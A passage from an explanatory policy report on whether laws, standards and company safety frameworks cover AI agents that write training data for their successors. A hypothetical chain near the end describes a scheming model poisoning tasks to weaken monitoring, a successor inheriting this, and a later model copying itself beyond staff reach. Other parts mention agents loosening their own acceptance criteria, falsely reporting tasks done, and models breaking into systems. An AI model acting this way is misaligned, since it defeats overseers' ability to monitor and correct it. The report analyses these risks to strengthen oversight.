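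New York's regulator has more discretion, however. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The act requires the statement to name the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and lets the office decide what else to require. The office could therefore ask who approves an agent's data-generation objectives without a new law, although a company might challenge the question as too remote from catastrophic risk.

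### Auditors before audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. As Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes them, neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have audits. Xinhua reports that SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

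The register may still improve data audits, which have too few qualified people and agreed standards. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Newsom also set up a working group in September to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposals the group received. Anthropic wants auditors to work inside the leading companies but be paid from a state-run fund that the companies pay into, so that auditors have less reason to go easy on them. It also wants courts to be able to stop a dangerous model's release, its internal use or further work on it. An order against internal use could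 stop a model from generating data for its successor. OpenAI backed in-house auditors and shutdown controls but did not back the court orders. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

### Federal promises and guidance

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, all these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies have to persuade a court or Congress has to legislate. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also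 let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, if one exists.

The US federal government currently asks the largest companies for commitments. Under an accord signed with the White House in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

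The auditors will therefore start a month before they have common standards to audit against. They may use that month to prepare, but any audit they did in that time could only compare a company with its own rules. The accord could affect data-generating agents a great deal if the standards require companies to log changes to their training data, but hardly at all if they cover only released models. The accord is voluntary, though a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might face a claim that it had misled its customers.

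NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, publishes more detailed advice. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the invoice company, this could mean naming the person who answers for the agent, describing how the tasks might do harm, testing for that harm, and deciding what to do about the results. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) also recommends that developers assess how much of their training data is synthetic and check that it is not too uniform, to reduce the risk of model collapse. A developer could do both without knowing why its agent made the data.

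In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on agent security, and in February NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper considers how organisations can identify an agent, limit what it may do, and link its actions to whoever authorised them. An agent that uses an employee's login appears in the log under the employee's name. If the invoice agent had its own identity, the company could let it read invoices without giving it access to payroll records, and an auditor could tell its actions from those of the staff. But such a system controls only what an agent can access, so the agent could still loosen its acceptance criterion by changing files it is authorised to edit.

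### Singapore's four steps

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It addresses organisations that use agents they have built or bought, and sets out four steps that fit data generation fairly well.

1. **Assess and limit the risks beforehand.** The organisation decides whether the task suits an agent, then restricts the agent's tools, data and autonomy. The invoice company would give its agent invented suppliers and a public register, and keep customers' files out of reach.
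2. **Make people meaningfully accountable.** The organisation divides responsibility among its managers, staff and suppliers, and chooses the points at which a person has to approve the agent's action. It should also check that automation bias has not weakened this oversight.
3. **Use technical controls throughout.** Staff test the agent before they rely on it, introduce it gradually, and monitor and log what it does. For a data-generating agent, the tests should include attempts to change its own criterion.
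4. **Help users to act responsibly.** Users need to know what the agent can do and when to step in. The framework also warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over their work. A pharmacist who never calculates a dose, for instance, may eventually stop noticing wrong ones.

The second step comes closest to requiring human approval of the objective, but a company applying it could easily overlook edits to the recipe. The framework suggests approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Editing one line of a recipe looks trivial by comparison because anyone can change it back, but the edit becomes hard to undo once a model trains on the result. A company that follows the framework should therefore also require approval for changes to the purpose, sources and acceptance criterion.

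Singapore's privacy regulator has proposed a separate guide to generating synthetic data, which Momha notes treats such data as a way to protect privacy. Anyone whose agent writes synthetic patient stories would need the guide to help with the risk of identifying patients, and Singapore's agent framework to help with the question of who decides what to generate.

### China's checks on training data

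China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) are binding on companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to research and development that leads to no public service. Companies must use data from lawful sources, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take steps to make training data accurate and diverse. When people label data, the company must write clear labelling rules and check samples of the work. Regulators can inspect a service and demand an explanation of the sources, scale and types of its training data, which is a stronger power than any American regulator has under AB 2013.

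*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires companies to keep evidence of where their data came from, including records for material they produced themselves. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must pass. The committee's main concern is unlawful or harmful content, and its list of 31 risks includes political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

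This standard allows 160 of the 4,000 sampled items to fail. At the same rate, a dataset of ten million could contain 400,000 bad items and pass. If its only bad items were the 250 malicious documents that can plant a hidden trigger, the sample would have about a one in ten chance of including any of them, and finding one would not fail the dataset. The test is a reasonable way to estimate how common bad content is, but it offers little protection against rare faults.

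The same document bars one person from both labeling and reviewing data within the same task. If the rule applied to agents, it would stop a model from approving its own work. In Meta's computer-science experiment, for example, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and marked the answers. But the rule concerns human staff, so a company could obey it while one model did both jobs.

China has also required labels on AI-generated content, such as articles, pictures and voices, since September 2025. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require visible or audible labels on much of the content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in files' metadata that identify the service provider. A training set that never reaches the public would generally need no label. The labels can still help developers who collect data from the web, because software can use them to recognise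 machine-made material. But metadata often disappears when somebody copies text or takes a screenshot, so a missing label does not prove that a person made the content.

### What an ISO certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct any problems it finds. The standard's list of controls covers data acquisition, quality, preparation and provenance. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

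An outside body can certify the result. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It shows that the auditors found a working management system within a stated scope, not that any dataset is accurate or any model is safe. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, a year before the first known break-in by one of its models.

A buyer should first read the certificate's scope, since a certificate for a company's customer service chatbot provides no information about its data-generating agents. The buyer should then ask for the list of controls and exclusions. Even under a broad certificate, auditors could look at very few versions of an agent that changed its recipe five times a day, because it would go through about 1,800 between yearly visits. They could, however, check that the company had a procedure for approving changes and had followed it in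 a sample of cases.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear in 2024, covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality, and part 5 gives an organisation's governing body guidance on overseeing it. A measure of balance could reveal that every fraudulent invoice in a dataset came from a foreign supplier, but only if the company chose to compare fraud rates by supplier country. The standards provide ways to measure quality, but the company still decides what counts as good data, or lets its agent decide.

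Momha proposes documentation standards specifically for synthetic data. They would cover who generated a dataset and with which models, the assumptions built into the generator, the intended uses, the known limits, and every version of the data. A statement of assumptions might have exposed the dosing error if it had described the figures in the drug table as single doses. But an agent that never opened the PDF might not have identified this as an assumption. Software could prompt the agent to state the unit and time period of every figure it used, so that a pharmacist could check them.

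### Synthetic data in military AI

Armed forces have strong reasons to use synthetic data, because real examples from war are scarce and often secret. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, held a seminar on the subject in October 2024. The resulting report, Mantellassi's *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, explains that militaries use such data to train models for identification, targeting and planning. They can generate pictures of an object from many angles and in different conditions, or simulate an attack to test a system safely.

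Suppose an agent finds that a targeting model is bad at recognising lorries in snow, and generates 50,000 pictures to correct this. If every lorry in the pictures is a military one, the model could learn that a lorry in snow is a target, even if each picture is realistic and correctly labelled. Mantellassi warns that synthetic data can carry over biases from the original data and even reinterpret them, with potentially severe consequences in military use. Attackers could also poison the synthetic data, or use it to work out sensitive information about the original data.

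Participants in the seminar concluded that governance of synthetic data was immature in both civilian and military settings, but they did not agree on whether synthetic data needs new rules of its own. Mantellassi notes that some see it as a way around strict regulation, or as a useful way to comply with it, because synthetic data can protect privacy. Others point out that it carries many of the same risks as real data and can do similar damage to a model's accuracy and safety, so they want new rules to prevent gaps.

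The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and AB 2013 exempts systems developed for defence and available only to a federal body. International humanitarian law, however, requires many states to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, parties must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A thorough review of a targeting system would have to examine its training data, including why an agent generated those 50,000 pictures. But each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, so outsiders would seldom learn whether the reviewers had examined this.

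## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks cover models that make data for their successors?

The largest AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and describe what the company will do if its models reach them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI R&D automation. A model that makes training data for its successor is doing AI R&D even if it is only used inside the company, so these frameworks can cover work that the EU AI Act may not.

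### How a fault passes from one model to the next

A model can shape its successor by writing the tasks, deciding which answers count as correct, or designing the training. Suppose a model sometimes reports a job as finished when one step has failed. If it writes the example answers for the next model, some will contain the same kind of false report. If it also marks the next model's work, it may accept such reports as correct. The next model picks up the habit and writes examples for the one after that.

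Faster development leaves less time to catch a fault before it passes to a model's successors. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a fault appears just after one report and the next comes six months later, the fault can reach one successor in that time if each new model takes four months to build, or three if each takes two months.

Models already make data for their successors. Anthropic's researchers use a model called Model 2 to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software.

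It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

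Forecasts of rapid self-improvement go well beyond this evidence. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. Faults can pass between models even at today's pace of progress, so companies need to oversee the data whether or not these forecasts come true.

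### Three thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. For Google DeepMind's thresholds, the table uses the wording of the previous version, from September 2025.

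| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | High: a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
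| Who judges | The company; its chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk report | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company |
| What follows | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
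| Is making training data part of the threshold? | No, but the company plans to scan its training data | No | No |

Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI would reach Critical if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, or about four weeks in its own example. Doubling the speed of progress would leave it far from Critical on this measure. However, OpenAI would have to halt development after crossing its threshold, whereas Anthropic could continue.

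*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a superhuman research scientist or said which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but that the model's system card (the safety document published with it) named no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

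Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use because models capable of advanced AI research can be dangerous inside the company too. Version 3.1 of its framework put AI R&D and misalignment in the same chapter and added "tracked" levels to give earlier warning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgment.

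### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic's policy illustrates doubling with effective compute, which combines the growth in computing power with the growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. This gives a simple measure of the speed-up:

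$$
\text{speed-up} = \frac{\ln(\text{growth this year})}{\ln(\text{baseline growth per year})}
$$

Growth of 27 times would be a speed-up of 1.5 times, because ln 27 ÷ ln 9 = 1.5. To meet the threshold, progress must be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also run at twice the fastest rate that the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

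Anthropic revised this definition in July to exclude cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but stayed at ninefold with them. The tools would have doubled the exponential growth rate (ln 9 ÷ ln 3 = 2), but the threshold would not be met.

This part of the threshold measures how fast models improve, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of data-generating agents. In such a company, agents might write all the training data, choose its subjects and change the acceptance criteria without asking anyone, yet never trigger it, because people can lose control of the decisions behind a model without changing how fast it improves.

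### A threshold met by forecast

In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traces how this changed in the documents that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

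Forecasts are worth counting because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast they have not seen, and there was disagreement even about whether the threshold had already been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July, according to Zinner.

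It is unclear how much the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model probably had not crossed it. Anthropic could therefore argue that no existing model triggers the requirement. However, the policy's plan for what to do at the threshold includes risk reports reviewed by at least one outside party. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will show which reading the company has adopted.

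The same plan includes what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data at odds with its constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. This could catch an agent whose data taught Claude to deceive people, but it might miss one that quietly began accepting careless answers to medical questions, because such answers don't obviously contradict a statement of values.

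杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports a more direct promise from the 2 November filing. Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors entirely on its own, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company is considering a policy update to preserve human control. For training data, the update would have to specify which decisions need a person's approval, because otherwise a manager's glance at a weekly summary could count as substantial oversight.

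### From training data to loss of control

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways people could lose control of AI systems that do AI R&D. It covers cases in which the AI system carries out the harmful steps itself, and it assumes that the system is highly capable and schemes against its developer. The main danger is that such a system could pass its misalignment on to its successors.

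Training data is one way to do this. Anthropic listed "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the pathways to catastrophe in its February 2026 risk report, as Anthropic (2025) had done in a pilot report the year before. A hypothetical case could unfold like this:

1. Training gives model A an unwanted goal, avoiding restrictions. A behaves well in tests, and the company approves it for internal use.
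2. A writes 200,000 programming tasks for model B. In 2,000 of them, the answer that A marks as correct leaves a small gap in some monitoring software.
3. Another copy of A screens the tasks and passes them. An engineer reads 300 at random, including about three of the bad ones, and takes the gaps for ordinary shortcuts.
4. B trains on the tasks and learns to weaken monitoring. Its safety tests don't reveal this, because A helped to write them.
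5. B is more capable, so the company lets it maintain the real monitoring system and write the data for model C. Staff now see less of what their models do.
6. C acts against the company's instructions. Staff try to restrict it, but the logs are incomplete and C has copied itself to computers they don't know about.

The company could have prevented this at several points, but its safeguards weren't independent, because A wrote the tasks, screened them and helped to write the tests. The safeguards could therefore fail together more often than independent ones would. Five independent safeguards, each with an even chance of failing, would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. Screening by another developer's model and tests that A never saw would have made the company's safeguards more independent.

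The first step is the most speculative, because Apollo assumes a scheming model without trying to show that one exists. There is better evidence that traits can pass through harmless-looking data, at least under some conditions. A broad tendency to weaken monitoring would probably pass more easily than a detailed plan. In its February report, Anthropic treats limits on the spread of complex plans as one of its protections.

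A model might also write the same 2,000 answers without any scheming, if it had learned to treat monitoring as a nuisance because it slows programs down. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has warned that misalignment that is rare today could compound over generations of models.

### What Anthropic discloses about its training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company checks training environments and training data, including by trying to defeat its own monitors. It also discusses "Goodharting", in which training optimises for a measure and so makes it unreliable. This can happen to monitors that read a model's reasoning.

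Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes monitoring during training and a review before internal use. The company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The August report also disclosed failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several training incidents, including one in which Anthropic trained on examples of misaligned behaviour. The Next Web describes failures to exclude data from training, and evaluations that leaked into the training data. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It argued in part that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment, which is not a strong assurance about models that write training data. But few companies publish anything this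 detailed, and a company that disclosed no incidents would not necessarily have had fewer.

Outside checks still rely heavily on information the company provides. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research ability mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal risk report as a source. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot.

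### Rules that a company can rewrite

Company frameworks can cover models that are used only inside the company. Anthropic's risk reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also include any other internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. Companies can also change their frameworks quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while for much of that period the EU was working out an agreement to postpone its rules for high-risk systems.

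A weakness of these frameworks is that each company sets its own threshold, judges whether it has crossed it, and can change the consequences. Companies' past revisions to their frameworks have been mixed.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer required its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
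| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models for AI R&D | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did; introduced regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added earlier warning levels | Tighter |
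| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board, demand outside reviews | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Excluded steady progress from its AI R&D threshold; gave fewer staff the unredacted risk reports; promised to disclose every redaction | Mixed |

Anthropic defends the February change by arguing that if one developer pauses and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace. That could well be true, but it also means that the promise to stop weakens as competition grows. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition also gives companies a reason to hand more research to agents. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

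Companies may also be lenient when judging whether their own models have crossed a threshold. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's cybersecurity rating at High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, so a company will sometimes report an unwelcome result.

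Outside reviewers can correct such judgments if the company lets them. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, according to Mowshowitz.

California's SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in the frameworks it requires, but a company's safety promises may be in a different document. Anthropic's policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's document has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's code singles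 out. It has no separate tier for self-improvement. It covers manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier, a decision that Mowshowitz criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The law can therefore bring back a risk that a company has stopped tracking, but only if lawmakers have named that risk.

Anthropic's chief executive now also wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of AI development and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit would give reviewers more time, but a company could comply with it while its agents made every decision about the training data. Without waiting for a law, companies could add a second threshold that applies as soon as a model can change the purpose, sources or acceptance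 criterion of its successor's data without a person's approval.
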